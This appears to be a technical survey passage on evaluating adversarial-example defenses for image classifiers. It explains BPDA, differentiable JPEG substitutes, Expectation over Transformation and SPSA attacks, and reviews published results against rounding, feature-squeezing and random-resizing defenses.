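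To get around the rounding step, the attack followed the gradients of the network without it. After each update, the attack rounded the intermediate image and checked whether the classifier mislabeled it. It restarted the search several times from random points and kept the successful image closest to the original. The table shows the results on up to 100 test images per dataset, with L2 distances on a 0–1 pixel scale.

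| Dataset | Defense | Attack success | Average L2 | Average L2 without a defense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Median, 3×3 | 100% | 1.29 | 1.38 |
| MNIST | Median, 2×2 | 100% | 1.57 | 1.38 |
| MNIST | Rounding to 1 bit | 100% | 3.86 | 1.38 |
| CIFAR-10 | Median, 2×2 | 100% | 0.205 | 0.214 |
| CIFAR-10 | Rounding to 3 bits | 100% | 0.945 | 0.214 |

The median filter barely increased the distance the attacker needed to change an image. On MNIST, a 5×5 filter even made the attack easier, with an average distance of 0.612. Rounding forced larger changes, about 4.4 times as large on CIFAR-10, but an L2 distance of 0.945 is a typical change of only about 4 levels out of 255 across the image's 3,072 values.

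He and colleagues acknowledged that their search had no guarantee of success against rounding, because it relied on the optimizer happening to find images that stayed adversarial after rounding. They also searched directly among rounded images. For each pixel, the optimizer adjusted the probabilities of the permitted levels using Gumbel-Softmax, which makes random choices from a list differentiable. This attack also succeeded on every image, but at an average L2 distance of 7.49 for 1-bit MNIST, about twice that of the simpler search. Part of the distance is unavoidable because the attack can only produce rounded images, and rounding the clean digits moves them by 2.57.

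### Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation

BPDA, which Athalye and colleagues introduced in 2018, keeps the rounding in the calculation and replaces only its useless derivative. The simplest version assumes that g(x) ≈ x, in which case the derivative of g should behave roughly like the derivative of the identity function, which is 1. Putting the identity matrix in place of J_g in the chain rule gives

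∇ₓ f(g(x)) ≈ ∇_z f(z), evaluated at z = g(x).

The attacker computes the classifier's gradient at the transformed image and applies it to the original image as if the transformation weren't there.

The identity is a good substitute for rounding. The graph of a rounded value is a staircase that rises one level for every level of input, so its slope is zero on each step but 1 on average. The identity also has a slope of 1, and the average slope is what matters when an attacker changes thousands of pixels at once.

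With an L-infinity budget ε, the attack runs as follows.

1. Start from x′ = x, or from a random point within the budget.
2. Compute z = g(x′) with the real transformation.
3. Run the classifier on z. If the label is wrong, save x′ as an adversarial example.
4. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to z, as in an ordinary attack on the classifier.
5. Multiply it by the derivative of the substitute. With the identity, this leaves it unchanged.
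6. Move each pixel of x′ a small step in the direction of the result's sign, and clip x′ to the budget and the valid pixel range.
7. Repeat from step 2.

In the two-pixel example, the real transformation gives z = (3/7, 3/7) and a score of 3/7. The gradient of the score with respect to z is (2, −1), but the true gradient with respect to x is (0, 0). The identity substitute passes (2, −1) back to the pixels. To lower the score, the attacker moves each pixel by the full budget in the direction opposite to the sign of its gradient, which gives (0.339, 0.431). These values round to 2/7 and 3/7, and the score falls to 1/7. No point within the budget gives a lower score, since the second pixel would have to reach 0.5 to round up to 4/7.

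With smaller steps, the attack would take more iterations. A step of 0.01 takes the first pixel to 0.36, which still rounds to 3/7, so the score doesn't change. But the substitute gradient still points in the same direction, and the second step crosses the threshold. Athalye and colleagues note that BPDA often needs more iterations than an ordinary attack because each step is slightly inaccurate. They ran each attack until it converged, which took between 100 and 10,000 iterations.

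### Keeping the real transformation in the forward pass

If an attacker used the identity on both the forward and backward passes, the transformation would drop out, leaving the unaware attack on f. This makes no difference in the two-pixel example, because a linear score has the same gradient everywhere. In a real network, the gradients at the rounded and unrounded images can differ considerably. Running the real g on the forward pass gives the attacker the gradient at the image the classifier receives and shows whether that image fools it.

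With more elaborate substitutes, it is less obvious that the forward pass needs the real transformation. Athalye and colleagues tested this by using the substitute in both passes against two defenses. The attack became completely ineffective against PixelDefend, which cleans images with a generative model, and many times less effective against thermometer encoding, which replaces each pixel value with a row of zeros and ones.

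Software now makes the correct version of the attack easy to run. *advertorch v0.1* (2019), a library of attacks, includes a wrapper that takes any preprocessing function and a substitute for its backward pass. Using the identity function as the substitute takes one line of code.

### Results on bit-depth reduction and JPEG

Athalye and colleagues used the identity substitute to break both bit-depth reduction and JPEG in the set of defenses that Guo and colleagues had proposed. Their paper doesn't report a separate accuracy for either one. It reports that accuracy fell to 0% for the strongest of the five defenses, and that the attacker could force a chosen wrong label on every image. That was at the smallest budget Guo and colleagues had considered, a normalized L2 distance of 0.01. In its other unit, the root-mean-square change, the budget is 0.05 in the text and 0.005 in the results table.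 (Total-variance minimization and quilting also involve random choices, which call for a further technique.)

Other researchers have published the missing numbers, including Zhang and Gao's 1% accuracy with JPEG. *Mitigating Advanced Adversarial Attacks with More Advanced Gradient Obfuscation Techniques* (2020) reimplemented six earlier preprocessing defenses, including JPEG, bit-depth reduction and total-variance minimization. After 50 rounds of BPDA, accuracy was below 5% for all but one. The paper's own defenses are designed to make g(x) differ from x by a large, random amount, which undermines the assumption behind the identity substitute.

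Low accuracy under BPDA shows that a defense is vulnerable, because the attacker has produced working adversarial examples, but high accuracy may only mean that the substitute is a poor one. The same caution applies when the attacker could compute the derivative but uses the identity to save computation. For example, *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2025) uses the identity against defenses that clean images with a diffusion model, because exact gradients through such a model take a lot of time and memory.

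### Thermometer encoding

Some transformations don't return an image, so an attacker can't replace them with the identity. Thermometer encoding turns each pixel value x into l numbers, where the k-th number is 1 if x > k/l and 0 otherwise. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Buckman and colleagues proposed it in 2018 to break the linear behavior that Goodfellow and colleagues had blamed for adversarial examples. Ordinary gradient descent does not work on the encoded values, so Buckman and colleagues designed an attack, LS-PGA, to test the defense.

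The general form of BPDA needs a differentiable function that resembles the encoding. Athalye and colleagues chose

h(x)ₖ = min(max(x − k/l, 0), 1).

For x = 0.66, this gives 0.56, 0.46, 0.36, 0.26, 0.16 and 0.06, followed by four zeros. Rounding these up gives the thermometer code. The paper's formula rounds down, which would turn all ten values into zeros. The attack computes the real code in the forward pass and uses the derivative of h in the backward pass.

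The next table compares the two attacks on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.031.

| Network | Accuracy under LS-PGA | Accuracy under BPDA |
|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding, ordinary training | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding, adversarial training | 80% | 30% |

Without adversarial training, accuracy fell to 1% at half that budget, so the encoding gave no measurable protection. With adversarial training, accuracy was 30%, well below the 47% that the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues kept without the encoding. Athalye and colleagues explain that the encoded network was trained against LS-PGA, a comparatively weak attack, and so did not learn to resist a stronger one.

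### Warning signs of obfuscated gradients

Athalye and colleagues use the term "obfuscated gradients" for defenses whose design makes the gradient useless to an attacker. They distinguish three causes. Non-differentiable steps, such as rounding, or numerical errors "shatter" the gradient. Random choices at test time make it unreliable. Very deep computations can make it vanish or explode. Of nine defenses accepted at ICLR 2018 and presented as secure against attackers with full access, seven relied on obfuscated gradients. The researchers broke six of these completely and one partially, each under the threat model defined in its own paper.

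An evaluator can often spot the problem before anyone writes a better attack. The same paper lists five signs:

| Observation | Why it is suspicious |
|---|---|
| One-step attacks do better than iterative ones | With full access, an iterative attack should be at least as strong, so it has probably got stuck |
| Black-box attacks do better than white-box ones | The white-box attacker knows everything the black-box attacker knows |
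| Attacks with no limit on the perturbation fail on some images | The attacker could replace the whole picture, so any classifier should fail |
| Random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss | A working gradient should lead to them more efficiently |
| A larger budget does not raise the success rate | More room should always help the attacker |

Thermometer encoding showed the second sign. Adversarial examples made on an ordinary adversarially trained network cut the defended model's accuracy to 67%, while the white-box LS-PGA attack left it at 80%. The two-pixel model shows the fourth sign, since random guesses succeed 29% of the time and attacks using the exact gradient never do.

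The first sign applies only to attacks on the complete defense. In the tests with unaware attackers, the attacks did not compute gradients through the filter, so FGSM's advantage over iterative attacks after filtering came from differences in how well the attacks transferred. Athalye and colleagues also caution that their list of signs may not catch every case.

### Differentiable versions of JPEG

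JPEG's obstacle is confined to rounding, so an attacker can also rebuild the whole procedure with a smooth version of that one step. Shin and Song (2017), in *JPEG-resistant Adversarial Images*, did this before BPDA had a name. They wrote the color conversion and the DCT as matrix multiplications, averaged the color channels over 2×2 squares, and replaced rounding with

round(c) + (c − round(c))³,

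where c is a DCT coefficient divided by its quantization step. The result differs from true rounding by at most 0.125, and its derivative is 3(c − round(c))².

Unlike the identity, which treats all coefficients alike, this derivative is larger for coefficients closer to jumping to the next level. At quality 75, a coefficient of 5 with a step of 12 gives c = 0.42 and a derivative of 0.52. A fine-detail coefficient of 3 with a step of 34 gives c = 0.09 and a derivative of 0.02. The attack therefore concentrates on coefficients that are about to jump and largely ignores those that compression will set to zero.

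Shin and Song attacked a ResNet-50 on 1,000 ImageNet images with iterative FGSM, using their approximation of JPEG in both the forward and backward passes. They then tested the resulting images with TensorFlow's JPEG implementation. The table shows how often the classifier gave the attacker's chosen label at a perturbation limit of 7/255.

| Attack computed on | No JPEG | Quality 75 | Quality 50 | Quality 25 |
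|---|---|---|---|---|
| The bare network | 99.2% | 9.6% | 0.8% | 0.1% |
| The network behind JPEG at quality 25 | 1.3% | 3.3% | 14.2% | 64.5% |
| All four systems together | 97.2% | 90.5% | 84.2% | 69.1% |

The first row appears to show strong protection. In the second row, an attacker who knows the quality setting defeats even heavy compression, but the resulting images are too specialized to work at other settings. The third row shows that keeping the quality secret would not protect the defender at these settings. The attack combined gradients from all four systems, giving more weight to those it was fooling least, and the images worked against each of them. The average L2 distance rose modestly, from 3.89 for the attack on the bare network to 4.41. Shin and Song report a 691-fold gain, which is accurate but depends on a baseline of one successful image in a thousand.

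Their success with a substitute in both passes seems to conflict with Athalye and colleagues' finding that the real transformation must be used in the forward pass. The substitute probably works because the cubic function is so close to true rounding that the classifier receives nearly the same image either way. *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* (2022) also uses the cubic function in both passes, for JPEG and for reducing color precision.

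Later work has tried several other substitutes for rounding. *JPEG Inspired Deep Learning* (2024) lists three from the literature: adding uniform random noise as wide as the quantization step, the cubic function, and treating the step as the identity in the backward pass. *TAFIM* (2021), which adds small changes to portraits to protect them from face-manipulation software, tested the sine formula

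c − sin(2πc) / (2π).

Unlike the cubic function, the sine formula has no jump at half-integers, but it approximates rounding less accurately near them. *TAFIM* compared it with the identity and with a "soft" version that, as in BPDA, rounds exactly in the forward pass and uses the sine formula's derivative in the backward pass. The sine formula gave the best results, and the soft version was close behind.

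Many of these papers were not written to break a defense. *Neural Imaging Pipelines* (2019) built a differentiable JPEG model for image forensics. *Generating Robust Adversarial Examples against Online Social Networks (OSNs)* (2023) used one to make adversarial images that survive the compression social networks apply to uploads. *MetaCloak-JPEG* (2026) protects personal photographs from deepfake generators. It uses exact rounding in the forward pass and replaces rounding with the identity in the backward pass. Its optimizer moves the perturbation into the low and middle frequencies that compression preserves. The paper calls this use of the identity for adversarial examples novel, although Athalye and colleagues had applied it to JPEG in 2018.

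### Attacks on the feature-squeezing detector

The detector in *Feature Squeezing* compares the classifier's predictions before and after filtering. It easily catches the gray square of 0.49 and 0.51 values that defeats a stand-alone 1-bit filter, because the two predictions differ greatly. To fool the detector, an attacker must find a misclassified image for which the two predictions nearly agree.

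He and colleagues attacked an early version of the feature-squeezing detector, which compared three copies of each input: the original, a rounded one and a median-filtered one. Their optimizer weighted gradients from the original and median-filtered copies equally. It took none from the rounded copy, because rounding has no useful gradient, but included that copy when checking whether the detector would raise an alarm. With 1-bit rounding and a 2×2 median filter, the attack succeeded on every MNIST image, at an average L2 distance of 4.76. With 3-bit rounding and the same filter, it succeeded on every CIFAR-10 image, at an average distance of 0.601. The detector's disagreement score averaged 0.168 for these CIFAR-10 images and 0.225 for the clean originals, so the adversarial images looked less suspicious on average.

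The CIFAR-10 distance is smaller than the 0.945 that He and colleagues needed against rounding alone, although a detector that includes rounding should be at least as hard to fool. Their search against rounding was probably less efficient. All these distances are upper limits on what an attacker needs. The researchers call the distances small on both datasets. That is fair for CIFAR-10, but on MNIST a distance of 4.76 amounts to a typical change of 0.17 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1.

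The same paper tested whether weak defenses become strong in combination, using two more systems that don't transform the image. One was a group of MNIST classifiers, most of which specialize in easily confused classes. Fooling all the relevant members at once raised the average distance by 81%, to 2.50. The other combined three separate detectors on CIFAR-10, and fooling all three raised the average distance from 0.11 to 0.18. This combination added so little partly because images made to fool one detector also fooled a different one 18% to 96% of the time, depending on the pair.

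*Feature Squeezing* then ran the attack of He and colleagues, using their code and with no limit on the perturbation, against its final MNIST detector. This detector had a much stricter alarm threshold, 0.0029 instead of 0.3076, and protected a different network. The attack succeeded on 68% of images when any wrong label would do, on 44% when the target was the next class, and on 24% when it was the least likely class. Each image took about 20 seconds, roughly 60 times as long as the original CW-L2 attack. *Feature Squeezing* objected that the successful images were often unrecognizable or obviously suspicious, with some pixels changing by 0.8 to 0.9 on average. Clipping the perturbations to 0.3 reduced the success rates to 1%, 0% and 0%.

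The clipped figures are weak evidence of robustness. The attack keeps the L2 distance small but can still make large changes to individual pixels. If the researchers clipped finished perturbations, as their description suggests, they cut off the changes the attack depended on. An attack that searched within a limit of 0.3 from the start could do better. Quantization may give some real protection on MNIST, where most pixels are far from the 1-bit cutoff, but that advantage doesn't carry over to photographs. The researchers ran this test only on MNIST, partly because they had no differentiable version of the non-local means filter that the other detectors use.

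They also tried drawing the 1-bit cutoff at random around 0.5, which reduced the three success rates to 17%, 16% and 8%. An attacker who optimized against cutoffs of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 together raised them to 46.5%, 34.5% and 28.5%. The 28.5% is higher than the 24% against the fixed cutoff, although the images were more distorted.

Sharma and Chen (2018), in *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength*, showed that an attacker can ignore the filters. They computed attacks on the bare classifier and raised κ, the margin by which the wrong class has to win. With a large enough margin, the filtered copy also gets the wrong label, so the predictions agree and the detector doesn't flag the image. They compared CW-L2 with EAD, a variant that also penalizes the sum of absolute pixel changes. The success rates below are for untargeted attacks on 100 images per dataset.

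| Dataset | κ | CW-L2 success | CW-L2 average distance | EAD success | EAD average distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10 | 0% | 1.96 | 24% | 2.29 |
| MNIST | 20 | 15% | 2.47 | 80% | 2.77 |
| MNIST | 40 | 87% | 3.59 | 97% | 3.80 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 32% | 0.27 | 46% | 0.38 |
| CIFAR-10 | 30 | 78% | 0.71 | 78% | 0.88 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 96% | 1.42 | 94% | 1.55 |

The original tests of the detector used κ = 10, the weakest setting here. Sharma and Chen describe the visual distortion as minimal. This is more plausible for CIFAR-10 than for MNIST, where EAD at κ = 40 changed some pixels by almost the full range from black to white. They acknowledge that iterative FGSM clearly distorted the digits when it was strong enough to succeed every time. On CIFAR-10, the same attack fooled the detector on every image without changing any pixel value by more than about 0.07.

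## Attacks on randomized transformations

A defense can choose its transformation at random for each image, as *Feature Squeezing* did when it varied the rounding cutoff. Guo and colleagues thought it was crucial that an attacker couldn't predict the choice, and Xie and colleagues relied on the same unpredictability by randomly resizing and padding images. In 2018, researchers broke both defenses by optimizing adversarial examples against the average over the possible transformations.

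### Random resizing and padding against better-informed attackers

Xie and colleagues tested their defense on 5,000 ImageNet images that all four of their networks classified correctly, so accuracy started at 100%. Randomization alone lowered it to 97.3% for Inception-v3 and to between 98.3% and 99.3% for the other three networks.

They then compared three attackers. The unaware attacker computed adversarial examples on the undefended network. The single-pattern attacker knew about the resizing and padding but optimized against only one layout, with the picture at its original size in the center of the frame and 16 rows or columns of zeros on each side. The ensemble attacker optimized against 21 layouts at once. These combined five picture sizes with five positions (the four corners and the center), except that the largest size had only one position because it fills the frame. This attack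 was slow, so they ran it on only 500 of the images.

The table gives the accuracy of Inception-v3, with ε on the 0–255 scale.

| Attack | No defense | Unaware | One known layout | 21 known layouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, ε = 2 | 33.2% | 65.1% | 63.8% | 41.2% |
| FGSM, ε = 5 | 31.1% | 54.5% | 53.9% | 34.0% |
| FGSM, ε = 10 | 33.0% | 52.4% | 51.8% | 32.8% |
| DeepFool | 0% | 98.3% | 98.2% | 81.3% |
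| CW-L2 | 0% | 96.9% | 97.4% | 62.9% |

Knowing one layout barely helped the attacker, but knowing 21 lowered accuracy under CW-L2 from 96.9% to 62.9%. The lowest accuracy for this network was 32.8%, under FGSM at ε = 10. Without randomization, the network's accuracy against FGSM at that ε was 33.0%, so randomization gave no protection against a one-step attack that took 21 layouts into account.

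The last column also shows one of the warning signs of obfuscated gradients, since a one-step attack did much better than an iterative one with the same knowledge of the defense. The CW-L2 examples reduced accuracy to 0.6% on the 21 layouts they were optimized for, but they often failed on the random layouts that the defense drew, so the attack had overfit to those 21. The attack also stopped just past the decision boundary, which left its examples little margin for a new layout.

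Xie and colleagues interpreted the same numbers as a success for the defense "even under this very strong attack scenario". They wrote that the strongest attack would consider all 12,528 layouts, but called this "computationally impossible" because it would take extremely long and might never converge.

A smaller experiment reduced the number of layouts to four by enlarging each picture to 330×330 pixels and placing it in a 331×331 frame, which leaves one spare row and one spare column. The attacker optimized against three of the four positions, and the defense always used the fourth. Inception-v3 still classified 70.2% of the CW-L2 images and 97.2% of the DeepFool images correctly. The paper concludes that even a one-pixel difference in padding is effective. But this experiment measures how well an attack transfers to a layout that the attacker left out. An attacker facing a real four-layout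 defense would include all four, which requires computing four gradients per step.

Their strongest system put the random layers in front of a network trained with ensemble adversarial training. It kept 86.1% accuracy against CW-L2 with 21 known layouts. Without the random layers, the same network had 0.9% accuracy against CW-L2, so nearly all of the protection against this attack came from the randomization.

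### The NIPS 2017 contest

Xie and colleagues entered this system in the NeurIPS 2017 competition and placed second among 107 defenses. They averaged predictions over 30 random layouts per image, flipped the image half the time, and narrowed the range of sizes to 310–330 pixels. The entry scored 0.924, while ensemble adversarial training without the random layers scored 0.773 and placed 56th.

*Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018) describes the rules. Attack teams submitted programs that had 500 seconds to alter each batch of 100 images, within an L-infinity budget of 4, 8, 12 or 16 levels out of 255. The programs could not query the defenses. A defense's score was its average accuracy over all the attacks on 5,000 secret images. The attackers did not know that this entry contained random layers, so its second place is another result against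 unaware attackers.

The average also hid large differences between attacks. After the contest, the organizers computed each defense's accuracy against the attack that hurt it most. This was 25.2% for the entry by Xie and colleagues and 11.8% for the winning denoiser. The defense with the highest accuracy on this measure, 53.6%, had placed 24th.

Sangxia Huang, who came second in both attack tracks, had already found a way to handle random transformations. He optimized his images against several networks and averaged the gradients over random distortions so that the images would transfer to classifiers he had never seen. He wrote that he knew of no earlier description of this idea for attacking image classifiers. His untargeted attack fooled every defense on at least 34.1% of the images, the highest such minimum in the contest. But the distortions severely reduced the success of his targeted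 attacks, which try to force a chosen label, even on networks whose weights he had.

### Expectation over Transformation

The general method is Expectation over Transformation, or EOT. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, developed it to make physical objects that fool a classifier from many angles. Ordinary adversarial examples tend to stop working when the camera moves or the light changes. EOT treats these changes as a random function t drawn from a distribution T, and searches for the input x′ that maximizes

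E[ log P(y* | t(x′)) ] − λ · E[ d(t(x′), t(x)) ],

where E is the average over draws of t, and y* is the label the attacker wants. The first term rewards a high probability of that label across all the views. The second keeps the altered object looking like the original, with d measured in a color space designed to match human perception. The constant λ sets the balance between the two.

Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues first applied this method to 1,000 2D images, which they randomly rotated by up to 22.5 degrees, rescaled, shifted, brightened or darkened, and altered with noise. They tested each image under 1,000 new random transformations, and the classifier gave the attacker's label to 96.4% of the views on average. For computer-rendered 3D objects, seen from any angle, the average was 83.4%.

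They then had two objects 3D-printed and took 100 photographs of each. The classifier labeled a turtle as a rifle in 82% of the photographs, as another incorrect class in 16%, and as a turtle in 2%. It labeled a baseball as an espresso in 59% and correctly in 10%. No one can model a printer, a camera and the lighting exactly, so the researchers optimized over a rough approximation of them. The objects still fooled the classifier in most photographs, which suggests that an attacker may not need to know a defense's distribution of transformations precisely.

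Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues conclude that defenses based on random transformation are not secure. Their objects alone don't quite establish this, because the method had no fixed perturbation budget and some of the changes were noticeable. They acknowledge that a wider range of transformations generally requires a larger perturbation. They also note that no attack can survive a transformation that replaces every pixel with a random value, though no classifier could use the resulting image either. Whether EOT defeats a particular defense within a particular budget is therefore an empirical question.

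### Why the attacker can average gradients

Against a defense, the attacker maximizes the average loss over the random draws while staying within the budget. The defense by Xie and colleagues has a finite number of layouts tᵢ, each with a probability pᵢ, so the average loss is a plain sum:

L̄(x′) = Σᵢ pᵢ · L(f(tᵢ(x′)), y).

The derivative of a sum is the sum of the derivatives, and the probabilities don't depend on the image, so

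∇L̄(x′) = Σᵢ pᵢ · ∇L(f(tᵢ(x′)), y).

The gradient of the average is the average of the gradients. Resizing and padding are differentiable for any one layout, so the attacker can compute each gradient as usual.

The attacker can estimate the average gradient from a sample of layouts instead of computing all 12,528 terms at every step, which would be slow. The number of samples needed depends on how much the gradients vary between layouts, not on how many layouts there are.

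1. Start from the original image or a random point within the budget.
2. Draw k transformations at random, as the defense would.
3. For each one, transform the current image, run the classifier and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the untransformed pixels.
4. Average the k gradients.
5. Move each pixel a small step in the direction of the average's sign, and clip to the budget.
6. Repeat from step 2 with new draws.

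With 30 draws per step, 1,000 steps take 30,000 gradient computations, while computing the exact average at every step would take about 12.5 million. The new draws in step 2 matter as much as the averaging. Xie and colleagues also optimized against several layouts at once, but they used the same 21 throughout, so the attack could fit those 21 and fail on the others.

### An example with two layouts

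Suppose a defense uses one of two layouts, A and B, with equal probability, and the attacker can change two pixel values by up to 1 each. The margin is the score of the correct class minus the highest other score, so the classifier is wrong when the margin is negative. Let the margin be 1.5 under both layouts before the attack, and let the loss be the negative of the margin, with gradient (3, −1) under A and (1, 3) under B. If the model is linear, changes of δ₁ and δ₂ give

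margin under A = 1.5 − 3δ₁ + δ₂,
margin under B = 1.5 − δ₁ − 3δ₂.

| Attack computed on | Gradient | Perturbation | Margin under A | Margin under B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layout A alone | (3, −1) | (1, −1) | −2.5 | 3.5 |
| The average of A and B | (2, 1) | (1, 1) | −0.5 | −2.5 |

The attack on A alone makes the classifier more confident of the right answer under B, where the margin rises from 1.5 to 3.5. A test that used it would find that the defense works half of the time. The attack on the average gives up some of its lead under A and fools the classifier under both layouts. (Layout B alone happens to give the same perturbation as the average, so an attacker who had picked B would have succeeded by luck.)

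Randomization does help for some images in this example. If the margin before the attack were 3, the attacker could defeat either layout alone, since the full budget lowers either margin by up to 4, but no single perturbation could defeat both. Both margins shrink as δ₁ grows, so the attacker's best choice is δ₁ = 1. Fooling A then requires δ₂ below 0, and fooling B requires δ₂ above 2/3. The two requirements conflict whenever the original margin is 2.5 or more. The random layout therefore doesn't protect images close to the decision boundary, but for images further away the attacker must use a larger perturbation or accept failure on some draws.

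### The effect of too few samples

The same example shows what happens when an attacker draws too few transformations per step. Layout A pushes δ₂ down and layout B pushes it up. With one draw per step, an attack that follows only the sign of the gradient moves δ₂ in the wrong direction half the time, so δ₂ wanders instead of rising, and it must exceed 1/6 to fool the classifier under B. With ten draws per step, the average gradient points the wrong way only if two or fewer of the ten are B, which happens 5.5% of the time.

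*Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* treats the attack as a stochastic optimization problem, where the variance of the estimated gradient determines how well the attack works. Averaging the gradient over k independent draws of the transformation divides that variance by k, so the estimate's typical error shrinks by a factor of √k.

Published attacks differ in the number of draws they use. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues averaged over 40 views of each rendered object, but reused up to 80% of them from one step to the next because rendering was slow. *Stochastic Security* (2020) reports that attacks on random classifiers usually use around 10 to 30 draws.

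Two recent papers have measured how the number of draws per step affects the attack, with somewhat different results. *DRIFT* (2025) ran PGD against a random defense with 5, 10 and 20 draws per step, and robust accuracy fell with each increase at every budget. Going from 5 draws to 20 lowered it by 5.8 percentage points at a budget of 1/255 and by about 19 points at budgets from 4/255 to 8/255. At 8/255, going from 10 to 20 draws lowered it by 6.3 points, so even 20 draws may overstate the defense's robustness. In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026), raising the number from 1 to 5 helped the attack substantially, but raising it to 10 added little and took much longer. That paper measures how well adversarial examples transfer to other systems, so a better gradient for the attacked system may matter less there.

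*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) re-evaluated a defense that randomly drops pixels and rebuilds the picture by matrix estimation, which resembles total-variance minimization. The defense's creators had attacked it with BPDA, using the identity as a substitute for the whole transformation, but had not averaged over the random masks. The re-evaluation averaged the gradient over 40 masks at each step. The paper also proposed keeping the true derivative of the pixel-dropping step, which is differentiable, and using BPDA only for the matrix estimation.

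Randomness also makes it harder to tell whether an attack has succeeded. A randomized classifier can mislabel an image on one run and label it correctly on the next, so a test that runs it once may count an unlucky draw as a successful attack. *Stochastic Security* argues that a defender should average the predictions over many draws, and that an evaluator should use enough draws to estimate this average reliably. For its own defense, which cleans images with a generative model, about 150 draws gave stable results. A stricter test counts an attack as successful only if the classifier is wrong on every one of several runs.

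### Random resizing and padding under EOT

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner used EOT to attack random resizing and padding in front of Inception-v3, and accuracy fell from 32.8% to 0.0%. They counted an attack as successful only if the classifier was wrong on all 10 runs. The attack also made the classifier assign a randomly chosen wrong label to every image, which is harder than causing just any mistake. Their L-infinity budget was 0.031, smaller than the 10/255 (0.039) used for the original 32.8% result.

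The 10-out-of-10 rule makes this a strong result, because an adversarial example that fools 90% of the layouts passes ten runs only 35% of the time. The attack's examples always passed, so they must work on almost all 12,528 layouts, which Xie and colleagues had thought might be infeasible. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner also argue that taking ten seconds to attack instead of one does not make a defense more robust.

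The published 0.0% accuracy is for Inception-v3, not the adversarially trained network that Xie and colleagues entered in the contest. But without the random layers, that network had almost no resistance to iterative attacks, so the layers probably did not protect it for long either.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner also attacked stochastic activation pruning, a defense that randomly switches off neurons in the network and does not change the image. Its creators had tested it with a single gradient step computed from one random draw. With ten draws per step, EOT reduced its accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0% at a budget of 0.031. Under the stricter rule that an image counts as misclassified only if all ten runs are wrong, accuracy was somewhat higher but still below 10%.

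### Cropping, total-variance minimization and quilting

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner broke the cropping defense of Guo and colleagues with EOT alone, because cropping and rescaling are differentiable once the crop's position is known. The defense averages predictions over 30 random crops, which probably helps the attacker because it brings the system's output closer to the average that EOT optimizes.

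Total-variance minimization and quilting are both random and non-differentiable, so the attack combined EOT with BPDA. At each step, the attacker runs the real transformation and the classifier with several new random draws, passes each gradient back through a differentiable substitute for the transformation, and averages the gradients. In quilting, the list of nearest patches depends on the image, but the random choice from that list (the third nearest, for example) does not, so the attacker can still average over it. BPDA handles the jump when the list changes.

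The strongest of the five defenses kept more than 60% accuracy at a normalized L2 distance of 0.01. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner reproduced this result on Inception-v3, then reduced the accuracy to 0% with their own attack.

The paper gives two conflicting root-mean-square figures for this budget, 0.05 and 0.005. The smaller is more likely correct. If an image's pixel values have a root mean square of about 0.5, then 1% of that is 0.005, or little more than one level out of 255.

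Athalye, Carlini and Wagner attacked each transformation separately. They did not report an attack on the combination of the three random transformations, which was the best system of Guo and colleagues. They relied instead on the finding by He and colleagues that a group of defenses is usually not much stronger than its strongest member.

According to a footnote, Guo and colleagues said in private communication that quilting may be stronger against an attacker who does not fully know the quilting process. The 2018 attack assumed that the attacker knows everything except the random draws made at test time, including quilting's database of a million patches. A defender could build that database from private photographs, but any extra protection would last only as long as the database stayed secret. An attacker might build a similar database from public images and average over several versions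 of it, as the turtle's makers did with their rough model of a camera, but the paper reports no such test.

### An attack without gradients

Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, reached similar conclusions independently, using a method that never differentiates the defense. Simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation, or SPSA, estimates the gradient by trying out random changes. It draws a vector v that holds +1 or −1 for every pixel value, measures the loss at x + cv and x − cv for a small number c, and computes

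g = v · (L(x + cv) − L(x − cv)) / (2c).

If the loss is linear with gradient h, the fraction equals h·v, the sum of every hⱼvⱼ. Multiplying it by vᵢ leaves hᵢ plus terms hⱼvⱼvᵢ with j ≠ i, which average to zero because the signs are random. A single estimate is very noisy, but averaging many estimates gives the right direction and also smooths out the defense's own randomness. Because c is not infinitely small, the two measured inputs can fall on different sides of a rounding threshold, so the method can find a direction even where the exact gradient is zero.

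Uesato and colleagues tested both defenses on ImageNet with a perturbation budget of 2/255, about a quarter of the 0.031 that Athalye, Carlini and Wagner used.

| Defense | Accuracy in the original type of test | Accuracy under the stronger attack |
|---|---|---|
| Random resizing and padding | 36% | Below 1% |
| Input transformations of Guo and colleagues | 15% | 0% |

The left-hand figures differ slightly from those in the original papers because Uesato and colleagues tested every defense under the same conditions. The method needs only the class scores of the complete system, so an attacker who could query a quilting defense often enough would not need its patch database. The results also show that the 2018 breaks did not depend on a lucky choice of substitute for the backward pass.

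### Training against attacks that survive transformation

In *Augmenting Model Robustness with Transformation-Invariant Attacks*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2019) asked whether transformations can add some robustness when the attacker knows everything about them. Their classifier runs the same network on a fixed set of crops, nine for MNIST and eight for CIFAR-10, and averages the outputs. The crops are not random, so an attacker can compute the exact average gradient.

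The crops gave little protection without adversarial training. Accuracy under PGD was 0.5% on MNIST and 13.0% on CIFAR-10, and iterative FGSM reduced the CIFAR-10 figure to 0%. Yao and colleagues then trained the network on adversarial examples computed against all the crops together, as in EOT. Compared with standard adversarial training, this raised robust accuracy from 93.2% to 95.7% on MNIST, from 49.7% to 54.4% on CIFAR-10, and by 1.1 points on a reduced version of ImageNet, although the abstract gives the CIFAR-10 gain as 3.7 points. Training on adversarial examples made for one crop at a time gave 93.4% on MNIST, about the same as standard adversarial training.

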